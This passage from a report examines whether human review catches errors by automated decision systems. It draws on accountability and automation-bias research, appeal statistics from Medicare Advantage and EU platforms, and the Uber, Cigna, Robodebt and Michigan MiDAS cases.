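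The researchers scored the complexity of these thoughts from 1 to 7. Someone who wrote only that executions are barbaric scored 1, while someone who also worried about letting terrible crimes go unpunished scored higher. Before people had taken a position, those who expected to justify themselves to a stranger averaged 2.05, against 1.56 for the anonymous group. After people had taken a position, those who expected to justify themselves scored lower than the anonymous group, averaging 1.39 against 1.64. The prospect of being questioned seems to have made people consider objections while they were still deciding, but look for ways to defend themselves once they had decided.

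These differences are small on a seven-point scale, and complex thoughts are not necessarily correct. Everyone who had to justify their views knew before taking a position that they would have to, so the experiment did not test a surprise review. But it suggests that advance notice will not stop people from becoming defensive about decisions they have already made.

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews the wider research on when accountability reduces bias and when it makes bias worse. In an interview with Julie Beck (2017), *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable*, Tetlock said that people think more self-critically if they know before deciding that they will have to answer to an audience they respect but whose views they don't know, and if they feel no pressure to justify what they have already done. Tetlock judged that most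 forms of accountability do not improve decisions. A later review, *Lessons from five decades of experimental and behavioral research on accountability*, is more positive. It covers 266 experiments and reports many desirable effects, but also that they do not always carry over to public administration.

A welfare office could apply this by telling staff, before they choose the matching rules, that an outside auditor will examine a sample of suspensions. The staff should not know which kind of error the auditor cares about most. In the experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, people who knew whether their questioner was liberal or conservative shifted their stated opinions toward the questioner's side if they had time to think first. If the auditor arrives only after a scandal, the staff will probably spend their effort justifying the rules.

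The auditor must also decide whether to judge the team by its methods or its results. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) describes this choice for intelligence agencies. Judging methods is fairer to people who reasoned well but were unlucky, so it reduces the damage from outcome bias, but people may end up completing checklists as a formality. Judging results gives people freedom to find better methods, but also a reason to manipulate the results. At the food company Heinz, managers who received bonuses only if earnings rose each year changed the timing of shipments to produce steady growth. An office that rewarded low reversal rates might similarly see fewer reversals even if the number of errors stayed the same.

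Accountability can also affect reviewers, who may trust the system less if someone will check their own work. In *Automation*, Skitka measured how strong that trust can be by giving 80 students a simulated flight task. Half had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of 100 events, and students who used it missed an average of 2.44 of these six, compared with 0.18 for students without an aid. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its 6 wrong instructions, although they knew the gauges were always accurate. They still did better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without the aid.

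*Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) found that people made fewer errors from automation bias when they were held accountable for their accuracy or overall performance. *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) reports that people who felt accountable also showed less of this bias in a simulated cockpit. But in *Automation bias*, a study of professional pilots by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt responsible made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more careful people. Telling a reviewer that someone may audit her rulings takes little effort and is worth trying, but an office should test whether it changes how many errors she catches.

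### An experiment that would compare early and late review

None of these experiments compares a group that approves AI decisions in advance with a group that ratifies the same decisions later. Without that comparison, it is hard to say whether the better evidence available to a later reviewer outweighs the biases that come from judging a decision after it has been made.

A suitable experiment could use invented benefit cases with known errors and randomly assign trained officials to four groups. All the officials would read the same basic files and have the same amount of time for each.

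| Group | What officials learn about the suspension | What the group would show |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | The system proposes it | How many errors people catch in advance |
| Later review | It took effect on Monday | Whether people are less willing to cancel a decision already in force |
| Later review with outcome | It took effect on Monday, and the claimant did or did not lose her home | How much the outcome sways a ruling on the same evidence |
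| Later review with new evidence | It took effect on Monday, and the employer has since replied | How many more errors people catch by waiting |

The outcomes in the third group would have to be unrelated to whether the suspension was right, because otherwise officials could reasonably treat them as evidence. Half of each later-review group could work under a lapse rule and half under a stand rule, to test whether the rule changes how many files people open and how carefully they read them. The researchers would count the errors caught and the correct suspensions wrongly cancelled, and measure the share of the harm that a ruling could still have prevented or reversed.

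Some officials in every group should record their own judgement before seeing the system's decision. *AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) explains that without this earlier answer, researchers cannot tell whether someone who agrees with the AI was influenced by it or would have given the same answer anyway. Each official should also take part in only one group, since people who see several versions may guess the purpose and change their behaviour.

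The experiment would need to be large because the errors should be rare, as they are in most working systems. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in the catch rate from 40 to 30 percent, each group would have to judge about 356 errors. If each official reads 200 files and 2 percent of them contain an error, each official would see four errors, so each group would need at least 89 officials. Each group would need more in practice because some officials are consistently better than others. At two minutes per file, each official would spend nearly seven hours reading. Planting more errors would make the experiment smaller, but the errors would then be easier to find than they are at work.

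## Appeal and reversal figures from systems in use

In the experiments, researchers planted the errors, so they knew how many the reviewers missed. When a system is in use, usually nobody knows which of its decisions are wrong. Insurers and online platforms instead publish how many people asked for a review and how often the reviewer changed the decision.

### Refused treatments in Medicare Advantage

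Medicare is the US government's health insurance programme, mainly for people aged 65 and over. In 2024, private insurers covered 33 million people through Medicare Advantage plans. Under these plans, expensive care such as chemotherapy or a hospital stay usually requires the insurer's agreement to pay beforehand, called prior authorization. Appealing a refusal is after-the-fact review, because the refusal takes effect at once and the insurer reconsiders it only if the patient or doctor objects.

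Medicare Advantage insurers fully or partly refused 4.1 million of the 52.8 million prior authorization requests they decided in 2024, according to an analysis of federal data by KFF, a health policy research group (*Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*, 2026). Patients and doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the refusals, and the insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of those appealed. In total, insurers reversed about 380,000 refusals, and 3.6 million were never appealed.

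Appeal and reversal rates varied widely between insurers. Centene reversed 95.5 percent of the refusals it reconsidered and Kaiser 51.0 percent. Only 1.6 percent of Kaiser's refusals led to an appeal, compared with 19.9 percent at CVS Health. Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals and works with an affiliated group of doctors, who may settle many disagreements informally.

KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) reports that the six largest insurers reversed an average of 67 percent of appealed refusals in 2025. This average leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers, so the drop from 80.7 percent does not show that first decisions improved. Federal rules now require insurers to publish how long a first decision takes (the median is about a day), but not how long an appeal takes. Insurers may also publish percentages without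 counts, so one that reports reversing 0 percent of appealed refusals may have received no appeals.

Reversal rates were lower in two other programmes that KFF examined, at 47 percent in Medicaid managed care, which serves people on low incomes, and 43 percent in plans sold on the federal insurance marketplace. One possible reason, suggested by the inspector general of the US health department, is that Medicare Advantage insurers may check more carefully because any refusal they confirm automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The other two programmes have no such step. This explanation fits the research on accountability, but the programmes also cover different patients, so the comparison is only suggestive.

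### The errors behind 1,000 refusals

At the 2024 rates, 1,000 refusals lead to 115 appeals. The insurers reverse 93 of them and confirm 22. Nobody re-examines the other 885.

If the insurers ruled correctly on all 115 appeals, at least 93 of the 1,000 refusals were wrong. If the 885 refusals that nobody appealed were all wrong too, the total would be 978. The true error rate could therefore be anywhere from 9.3 to 97.8 percent.

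| Assumption about the 885 refusals without an appeal | Wrong refusals among all 1,000 | Share of errors that appeals corrected |
|---|---|---|
| None were wrong | 93 | 100% |
| Wrong a tenth as often as the appealed ones | 164 | 57% |
| Wrong half as often | 450 | 21% |
| Wrong equally often | 807 | 11.5% |
| All were wrong | 978 | 9.5% |

The last column gives C in the correction formula, assuming that every reversal comes in time to help. With an 80.7 percent reversal rate, review could therefore be correcting anywhere from fewer than a tenth of errors to all of them. This range also assumes that the insurers judged the appeals correctly. If they reversed some sound refusals to avoid a dispute, the true error rate could be below 9.3 percent.

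How many reversals corrected an error also depends on what counts as an error. KFF points out that some requests may have lacked the documents needed to justify the treatment. An insurer that refuses an incomplete request and approves it once the documents arrive has arguably decided correctly both times, although the patient has had to wait.

### Refusals that involved an algorithm

Insurers use AI to review requests, but none of these figures separates refusals that an algorithm produced or recommended from the rest, so they cannot be used to calculate a reversal rate for algorithmic refusals. The federal data contain only totals for each insurer's contracts, with no breakdown by treatment. More specific claims come from lawsuits, such as the one over Cigna's bulk refusals of claims.

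The data may improve somewhat. According to KFF, the federal agency in charge of Medicare is testing more detailed reporting by plan and type of service, and expects to extend it to all plans in 2027. In January 2026 the agency also began a trial in six states that uses technologies such as AI to check requests in traditional Medicare, the part of the programme that the government runs directly. Appeals in that trial will come from cases in which the technology is known to play a part.

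Comparing the trial with earlier results would need care because reversal rates in traditional Medicare depend heavily on the service. In 2022, reviewers reversed 28.7 percent of appealed refusals overall, but 63.9 percent for equipment such as powered wheelchairs and 22.2 percent for certain outpatient hospital services. A different mix of services in the trial would change the overall rate even if AI made no difference.

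### Automated removals on social media

Online platforms publish more about their use of automation. The EU's Digital Services Act lets people complain to a platform, free of charge, when it removes their post, closes their account or leaves up a post they have reported. Article 20 requires suitably qualified staff to supervise the decisions on these complaints and forbids platforms to decide them by automated means alone. The first decision may be fully automated, so a person may not look at the case until someone complains.

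In the first half of 2025, Facebook removed 23.8 million ordinary posts in the EU, 81 percent of them automatically, according to Meta's *Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025). It received 2.25 million complaints about removals and restored 786,034 posts, or 35 percent. That is 95 complaints and 33 restored posts for every 1,000 removals, though some complaints concerned posts removed before January.

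Facebook also closed 108.7 million accounts, 97 percent of them automatically. Users made 3.8 million complaints about closed accounts, and Facebook restored 861,537. On Instagram, users made 11.9 million such complaints and got 4.6 million accounts back, according to Meta's *DSA Transparency Report* (2025). Facebook closed most of the accounts under its "account integrity" rules, which mainly target fake accounts. Someone running thousands of fake accounts may not bother to complain, so a lack of complaints is better evidence of correct decisions here than among Medicare patients.

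Meta does not publish a separate success rate for complaints about automated removals. But the share of removals that are automated differs so much between categories that a rough comparison is possible.

| Reason for removal from Facebook | Share removed automatically | Complaints per 100 removals | Share of complaints that led to restoration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 99% | 4 | 27% |
| Nudity and sexual activity | 94% | 14 | 55% |
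| Cybersecurity | 91% | 3 | 94% |
| Hateful conduct | 49% | 21 | 12% |
| Bullying and harassment | 15% | 23 | 17% |
| Violence and incitement | 11% | 18 | 16% |

Complaints succeeded more often in the three most automated categories. This may be because software makes more errors that a person can spot at a glance, such as mistaking a painting for a nude photograph. But the categories also differ in how clear their rules are. Two reviewers may disagree about whether a joke is hateful, and a reviewer who is unsure may leave the first decision in place.

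Facebook and Instagram decided complaints in a median of 0.9 hours, but this figure does not show how long a person looked at the post, or whether anyone looked closely. Meta lists roughly 7,900 reviewers by EU language and another 4,600 who handle material that needs no language skills. If they did nothing else, each would have had to decide about 12 complaints about removed posts and closed accounts per working day. A human check of every complaint therefore looks feasible, although the same people also make first decisions and review content from outside the EU.

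The supervision requirement leaves room for rubber-stamping, for instance if an employee merely confirms the answers software proposes. Outside checks have found problems with complaint handling, though not necessarily rubber-stamping. KPMG's *2024 DSA Audit Reports Benchmark* lists complaint handling among the duties with the most negative audit opinions. The European Commission has preliminarily found that Meta's system for challenging decisions breaks the Act, according to Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

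Across all platforms, users appealed 165 million decisions in the Digital Services Act's first two years and won 30 percent of the time, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Reversal rates varied widely between platforms. In the second half of 2025, YouTube reversed 9.6 percent of the decisions that users complained about, TikTok 46.2 percent and the clothing retailer SHEIN 93.5 percent, according to Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, which tallied the largest platforms' own reports.

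### Outside dispute bodies

Someone who disagrees with a platform can also turn to an independent dispute body under Article 21 of the Act. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the bodies that publishes detailed results, covers six platforms, including Facebook, TikTok and YouTube. It asks the platform for the disputed post and judges whether the platform applied its own rules correctly.

Appeals Centre Europe issued 10,285 decisions in the year to March 2026, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). It examined the disputed content in 2,907 cases and disagreed with the platform in 59 percent of them. In the other 7,378 cases, it ruled for the user by default because the platform had not sent the content within 30 days.

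In practice, a default ruling works like a stand rule. The platform loses the case by staying silent, as it would under a lapse rule. But the centre's rulings are not binding, so the post stays down or the account stays closed unless the platform chooses to act. The centre often cannot find out whether a platform has complied. After more than 1,000 rulings on cases from three groups that campaign against hate speech, it knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out.

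The default rulings also distort the totals. Maynard found that dispute bodies across the EU ruled against the largest platforms in 85.5 percent of the cases they decided in the second half of 2025. Appeals Centre Europe's own figure, including default rulings, is 88 percent. Most of that figure reflects missing evidence rather than a finding that the platform was wrong.

Even the 59 percent comes from a selected group of cases. Many concerned posts that platforms had left up, and campaign groups submitted many of those. The centre disagreed with the platform in 63 percent of cases about posts left up, 52 percent of nearly 600 cases about posts removed, and 35 percent of cases about closed accounts. But it examined fewer than 150 of the more than 5,000 eligible disputes about closed accounts. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 account disputes.

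When a dispute body has to ask the platform for evidence and the platform does not reply, the review fails the second test of meaningful review, which is independent evidence. The body also cannot reverse decisions. Its main influence is probably indirect. The centre has passed examples of hate speech that platforms missed to the European Commission, which can investigate and fine platforms.

### People who don't appeal, and the cost of waiting

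Many people do not know that they can appeal. Sunknowledge's *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms* cites a KFF survey in which many were confused by their insurance and did not know how to file an appeal. Others may be too ill, or may depend on a doctor's office that has no time for the paperwork. If the people who most need treatment are also the least able to appeal, the worst errors could be among the 885 refusals that nobody re-examines.

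The Act lets platforms suspend people who repeatedly make clearly unfounded complaints. Maynard counted 1.65 million such suspensions in the second half of 2025, 1.52 million of them by YouTube. Some such rule is needed, because a few people with automated tools could otherwise flood the reviewers. But the threat of suspension may also deter users from making justified complaints.

Insurers approved 48.7 million Medicare Advantage requests in full in 2024. Nobody appeals an approval, so the appeal figures don't measure how many of these requests insurers should have refused. Social media appeals partly cover this kind of error, because people who report a post can object if the platform keeps it. Facebook received 1.94 million of these objections about ordinary posts in the first half of 2025 and removed the post in 10 percent of cases.

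By the time a Medicare Advantage insurer reverses a refusal, the patient may have gone without treatment or paid for it. Insurers refuse requests for care after a hospital stay at much higher rates than other requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post Acute Care*, and a stay in a skilled nursing facility cost traditional Medicare an average of $16,000 in 2023. A patient who cannot pay that much upfront may go home without the care, and winning the appeal three weeks later is then of little use.

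Users whose accounts Facebook or Instagram has closed lose access to the whole service while they wait for an appeal decision. Decisions at Appeals Centre Europe took 65 days on average, and someone who sells through Instagram could lose a season's income in that time. A photographer in Czechia complained in December 2025 that Facebook had removed an artistic nude, and the picture reappeared in March.

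### How to read a reversal rate

A high reversal rate can mean that the first decisions were poor, but a fairly accurate system can also produce one if the people with good cases are the ones who appeal. Suppose that 130 of 1,000 refusals are wrong. If 91 of those 130 patients appeal, along with 24 of the 870 whose refusals were right, there are 115 appeals, and a perfect reviewer reverses 79 percent of them. These appeal and reversal rates almost exactly match the Medicare figures, although only 13 percent of the refusals in the example were wrong.

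Reversals may also result from new evidence, such as a missing test result that the doctor sends with the appeal, or from leniency. An insurer might give in because treating the patient costs less than arguing, and a platform might restore borderline posts to keep its users happy.

A low reversal rate such as YouTube's may mean that the original decisions were accurate, that reviewers rubber-stamped them, or that many of the complaints were hopeless. If a company makes it easier to complain and this brings in more weak cases, its reversal rate can fall even though it has fixed nothing.

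A blind re-review of a random sample distinguishes between these explanations. An auditor draws cases from all decisions, including those that nobody appealed, and gives each file to a qualified person, who decides the case afresh without knowing what the system or the appeal reviewer decided. To isolate the effect of new evidence, a second person can judge the same case from the file as it stood when the first decision was made.

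| Explanation | What a blind re-review would find |
|---|---|
| High rate: poor first decisions | Many errors, including among decisions nobody appealed |
| High rate: selective appeals | Few errors overall, but many among appealed decisions |
| High rate: new evidence | The first decision looks right on the original file and wrong on the later one |
| High rate: lenient reviewers | Many decisions that the appeal reviewer reversed look right even on the later file |
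| Low rate: accurate first decisions | Few errors among the decisions that reviewers confirmed |
| Low rate: rubber-stamping | Many errors among the decisions that reviewers confirmed |

Estimating the error rate does not require many cases. If a tenth of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 400 gives an estimate within about three percentage points of the truth, 19 times out of 20. At 20 minutes per file, reading the sample once takes about 133 hours. Comparing insurers or treatments would require a separate sample for each. Because experts disagree, two of them need to read part of the sample independently to show how much of the apparent error is disagreement.

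### Where someone has checked a sample

For a 2022 report on Medicare Advantage, the inspector general of the US health department had specialists re-examine a random sample of 250 prior authorization refusals that 15 large insurers had issued in one week of June 2019. The office estimated that 13 percent of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. The review was not blind, because the specialists knew that the insurer had refused every request in the sample.

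In the same year, according to KFF, patients and doctors appealed 7.5 percent of refusals, and insurers reversed more than eight in ten of the refusals appealed. That is somewhat over 60 reversals per 1,000 refusals, compared with about 130 errors per 1,000. Even if every reversal corrected one of those errors, appeals would have left about half of them uncorrected. Since far fewer than eight in ten refusals were wrong, this also suggests that the high reversal rate came mostly from selective appeals and new evidence.

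Meta also estimates, in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), that more than 90 percent of removals on Facebook and more than 87 percent on Instagram were correct worldwide. If the Facebook figure also held in the EU earlier that year, fewer than 100 of every 1,000 removals there were wrong. Facebook restored 33 of every 1,000 after complaints, so complaints may have corrected a third of the errors or somewhat more.

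That is a better result than the sample-audit example in the theory section, where review corrected 3 percent, but it relies on Meta's own account. Meta says it regularly audits random samples of decisions by its software and its reviewers, but it does not explain how it calculated the 90 percent or whether the auditors could see the original decision. Meta also judges the decisions by its own interpretation of its rules, and Appeals Centre Europe often interprets them differently.

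Meta also publishes a lower figure: Facebook and Instagram later reversed 4.1 percent of their automated decisions from the first half of 2025. This is not an error rate, because Meta warns that some restored posts had not been removed in error and that some errors are never reversed. For ordinary posts on Facebook, the rate ranged from 5.9 percent in Slovenian to 24.7 percent in Maltese, so some users can fare much worse than the overall average suggests.

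Social Media Today reports that TikTok removed about 112 million pieces of content in the EU in the second half of 2025, 93.8 percent of them automatically, and said that 97.6 percent of its automated decisions had proved correct. That implies about 2.5 million wrong automated removals, but by Maynard's count TikTok reversed around 7 million decisions after complaints in the same period. Many of these reversals may have concerned closed accounts or posts TikTok had left up. Without a published method, an outsider cannot tell whether that explains the gap.

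Sampling and complaints work best together. Meta says it tracks how often users successfully appeal each automated tool's decisions. If the numbers look abnormal, its engineers may have people check a sample of the tool's recent decisions, or may retire the tool. Complaints thus signal a possible problem and sampling checks for it, so one user's successful appeal can help people who never complained.

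## Court rulings and inquiries into reviews that failed

A successful complaint helps other people only if someone checks whether the same fault affected them. Courts, journalists and official inquiries have documented four systems where this check happened late or not at all: Uber's fraud software, the insurer Cigna's PxDx tool, Australia's Robodebt scheme and Michigan's MiDAS. These cases show how review fails but not how often, because a fault that an office notices and fixes quickly after a few similar complaints is unlikely to prompt an inquiry.

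### Uber's risk team

Uber closed the accounts of four drivers in Britain and Portugal for alleged fraud. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* dates the closures to between 2018 and 2020. Uber's software looked for fraud using dozens of rules, but Uber told the Dutch courts that a warning only started an investigation. Staff in Kraków then examined the case. Internal protocols required them to consider facts beyond the software's findings, and two of them had to agree before Uber closed an account.

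The Dutch law firm De Clercq reports that the Amsterdam District Court accepted this explanation in 2021 and found "meaningful human intervention". The Amsterdam Court of Appeal wanted evidence that the staff had influenced the outcome. On 4 April 2023 it ruled that Uber had closed three of the four accounts solely by automated means, which broke Article 22 of the GDPR. Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, quotes the appeal court's conclusion that the human checks were not much more than "a purely symbolic act".

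*Uber judgment*, a summary by the law firm BDK Advokati, gives the court's reasons. Uber had not explained how its staff affected the decisions, and the court saw no evidence that anyone had contacted the three drivers or let them respond. The messages about the closures did not specify what the drivers had done wrong. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court had no examples or figures for drivers the risk team had spoken to after a temporary block and before deciding whether to make it permanent.

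The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before closing his account, which the court took as sufficient sign that a person had been involved. An interview lets a driver explain a suspicious detour, so it can supply the independent evidence that a fraud score lacks, though the interviewer may still disregard the explanation.

If Uber's software had already blocked an account, the human team's check was both a later review of the block and prior approval of the permanent closure. Uber called the closures final and offered no way to reactivate the accounts, so a driver who objected had to go to court.

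The ruling also shows how a court can find a review inadequate without establishing what the reviewers were thinking. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, consider how English law could handle officials who rely too heavily on software. An official who follows a prompt without thinking may be "fettering" her discretion, which means giving up a choice the law requires her to make, and may also be breaking her duty to gather the relevant facts. English courts had not yet applied these principles to automation bias, and Kazim and Tomlinson warn that nobody can presume the bias just because an official uses a computer. The Amsterdam court avoided this problem by asking what Uber could show its staff had done.

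The court held that people have a right to an explanation of an algorithm only if the decision was fully automated. The three drivers got that right because the human check had failed, but the driver whom Uber had interviewed did not. Ljubiša Metikoš, a legal scholar in Amsterdam, objects in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (2023) that an algorithm can play a crucial part even when a person makes the final decision, and prefers a broader reading that the Austrian regulator adopted in 2020. Under the court's reading, a company that adds a genuine human check does not have to explain its software, even though a driver may need that explanation to show the reviewer what went wrong.

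In October 2023 the District Court found that Uber had still not given two of the drivers the information the appeal court had ordered it to provide. Penalties of €4,000 a day had reached €584,000. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, a statement by the drivers' union ADCU, says Uber had supplied only more detail about the human review that the appeal court had already dismissed.

Regulators took longer still. More than 170 French drivers complained in 2020, but the Dutch data protection authority did not fine Uber until August 2026. The fine was €824.99 million, for automated decisions made between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* reports that software had temporarily suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. *Automated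 decisions* (2026), by the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in these decisions.

Uber disputes much of this. In *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report by Sterling, Uber said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it had never automated a permanent removal, and that only 126 drivers in Europe had lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. The Dutch authority considers the violations to have ended. Uber has appealed, and there was no final ruling by October 2026. The fine does not compensate the drivers, and a Swiss digital-rights group is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

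### Cigna's 1.2 seconds per claim

Cigna's doctors approved refusals before they took effect, and patients could appeal afterwards. In March 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported from internal records that the PxDx system let the doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. Over two months in 2022 they refused more than 300,000 requests for payment this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

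At an average of 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 refusals take doctors 100 hours, compared with 50,000 hours at ten minutes each. One medical director, Cheryl Dopke, refused roughly 60,000 claims in a month, which is 20 hours' work at the average speed. In Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, a former Cigna doctor described the process as "click and submit" and said that 50 claims took 10 seconds.

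Automation bias hardly explains this, because a doctor who hasn't opened the file has nothing to compare with the software's output. The doctors had the medical training to spot an unjustified refusal, but the procedure let them sign without looking for one.

Cigna replied that PxDx was a standard review similar to those of other insurers, according to Healthcare Dive. The Hospitalist reports that the company described the technology as a way to verify the codes that doctors' offices assign to diagnoses and treatments. If the tool only compares codes, there may be little for a doctor to judge, and Cigna could have a case for fully automating the check. But that would be a reason to drop the doctor's signature, since a patient who sees it will assume a doctor has considered the claim.

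In July 2023 two members of Cigna health plans, Suzanne Kisting-Leung and Ayesha Smiley, sued in federal court in California. They allege that state rules require a "thorough, fair, and objective" review of each claim and that Cigna left this work to PxDx. According to Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* (2023), the plaintiffs also claim that around 80 percent of appealed refusals were overturned. Selective appeals could explain that rate, as with the Medicare figures.

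Even so, the appeals did little to expose the problem. Van Terheyden, a patient whose claim Dopke refused, suspected that she had taken little care over it, but he had no way of knowing that she had refused tens of thousands of others that month. An appeal could get his bill paid, but only company records revealed the 1.2-second figure. Cigna also had a financial reason not to change the process, which by Becker's account may save it millions of dollars a year when members don't appeal.

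### Robodebt and the rulings that stayed private

An independent tribunal repeatedly identified the fault in Robodebt, so critics could find it without leaked records. The scheme used income averaging, which took people's annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns A$13,000 in the first half of a year and nothing in the second half, when she claims benefits. Averaging assigns her A$500 for each of the year's 26 fortnights, so the scheme treats her as having failed to declare A$500 a fortnight while on benefits and demands money back. A later public inquiry found that the automation had "no ability to move outside of specific and defined action", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

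Someone who disputed a debt could ask the Department of Human Services for an internal review and then go to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which examines government decisions afresh. In 2017 the tribunal found that debts of this kind could not be legally enforced. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the inquiry that she had never read that finding (The New Daily, *Official never read key robodebt ruling*, 2023). A reviewer who accepts income averaging without question may correct a mistyped salary but will still confirm the student's debt, because the calculation followed the rules.

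The tribunal could cancel a person's debt, but its ruling applied only to that case. According to The Canberra Times, the Royal Commission found that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions" and went on averaging incomes. The department could have challenged the rulings before the tribunal's second tier, where the cases would have become public. It let them stand instead, giving up a few debts, and other recipients never learned that people like them had won.

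Successful appeals therefore had almost the opposite of their intended effect. Each one removed a person with a strong case and a reason to keep fighting, while the department kept sending notices to everyone else. In the fire-alarm theory of oversight, a complaint alerts an overseer who can change what the agency does. These rulings reliably reached only the claimant, the tribunal and the department, which wanted to keep sending notices.

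Terry Carney, a law professor and member of the tribunal, ruled against the government on Robodebt five times. He testified that he then lost his position (The New Daily, 2024). This does not prove that he lost it because of the rulings, but a reviewer who sees this happen to a colleague has reason to worry, which is why the EU's platform directive and Colorado's draft rules protect reviewers from retaliation.

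The government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful in 2019, two years after the tribunal's finding, and a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. In October 2022 the government dropped its investigations of almost 200,000 people. About 73,000 of them had never been told they were under review, so they could not have asked anyone to look at their case.

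The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) examined several outside checks that "did not or could not" stop the scheme, including the tribunal, the ombudsman and the information commissioner. It also described "dishonesty and collusion" to hide that the scheme had no legal basis, in a passage reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). More or faster reviews would have corrected more debts, but officials determined to keep the scheme could have gone on ignoring the reviewers' reasoning.

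The Robodebt royal commission made several recommendations to address the lack of a link between tribunal rulings and policy. It called for a system for alerting the department to tribunal cases that raise significant legal questions, and for the tribunal to publish more of its social security decisions. It also recommended that a body review automated decision-making and that business rules and algorithms be open to independent experts. The Australian Government accepted all 56 recommendations, at least in principle, and agreed that the existing checks should have stopped Robodebt long before the court did.

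### Michigan's second look at 62,784 cases

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using a computer system called MiDAS to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. The system also searched claims from the previous six years. It sent some cases to an investigator but decided most by itself. The agency then seized accused people's wages and tax refunds. The state later acknowledged that it had failed to have a person double-check the results, according to the news site Bridge Michigan. It eventually reopened cases that nobody had appealed.

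People could appeal afterwards, but many did not know in time that they needed to. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found in April 2016 that the agency had not properly notified people it accused in 2014. An earlier review by the auditor found that the accusation was upheld in only 8 percent of appeals. Here too, the figure could reflect which people chose to appeal.

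Claimants sued in state and federal court, and an initial check found that 93 percent of the fraud findings made without human review were wrong. Sander Levin, a member of Congress, called for a full review. The agency finished re-examining 62,784 cases in August 2017. WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) reports that these cases involved people who had received a fraud penalty and not appealed. The results below come from SBAM, a Michigan small business association.

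| Who made the original finding | Cases | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|
| MiDAS alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| MiDAS, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
| All cases | 62,784 | 70% |

These figures give an error rate for decisions that nobody challenged, which appeal statistics do not include. In Michigan, most people who did not challenge their decisions had a good case. By contrast, 13 percent of the sampled Medicare Advantage refusals were wrong, so the number of unchallenged errors in one system is a poor guide to the number in another.

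The reversal rate was about half as high for cases with an investigator, but human involvement may not explain all of the difference. MiDAS did not refer cases to investigators at random, and the referred cases may have contained more real fraud. Even with an investigator involved, 44 percent of the accusations did not hold up by the agency's own later judgement.

A reversal did not always mean the person had been entitled to the money. In an interim report, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) said it had found no overpayment in 5 percent of the reversals, which suggests that many of the others cancelled the accusation of fraud but not the overpayment. At that stage, the agency owed a refund in only 13 percent of the reversed cases, partly because it had often collected nothing. Still, someone who misreports a week's pay by mistake should not be found to have committed fraud.

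The agency was reviewing its own decisions, and its staff knew the cases came from a scandal, so they may have been generous in reversing doubtful ones. A blind re-review by outsiders would have been better evidence. But generosity alone is unlikely to explain tens of thousands of reversals, especially since the agency was admitting an error each time.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency was refunding more than $20.8 million by the end of the review, according to its *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). Compensation for the harm took much longer. Claimants filed the state lawsuit *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* in 2015 over property taken without due process, as the Michigan Attorney General (2022) describes it. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in 2022 that they were entitled to money, and the state agreed to pay $20 million.

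A judge approved the settlement in January 2024, more than eight years after the suit began. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports about 3,000 claimants, which works out to roughly $6,700 each before any legal costs. Tens of thousands of others had been falsely accused. According to Michigan Public (2022), the settlement excluded some people because of when the state first took money from them.

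### Correcting a case and correcting a system

Correcting a case changes the outcome for one person, while correcting a system means changing or stopping the rule that produced the error and then finding the other people it affected. An organisation can do either of these last two things without the other. If Michigan had only switched off automatic fraud findings, the people it had already accused would still have had penalties on their records.

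| System | Human step | What limited the review | What exposed the failure | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | Staff check before permanent closure | No evidence that staff contacted three of the drivers | Drivers' lawsuit | Three to five years from closure to the appeal ruling |
| Cigna PxDx | Doctor's signature before refusal; appeal afterwards | Doctors did not open the files | Journalists with internal records | Single refusals corrected on appeal |
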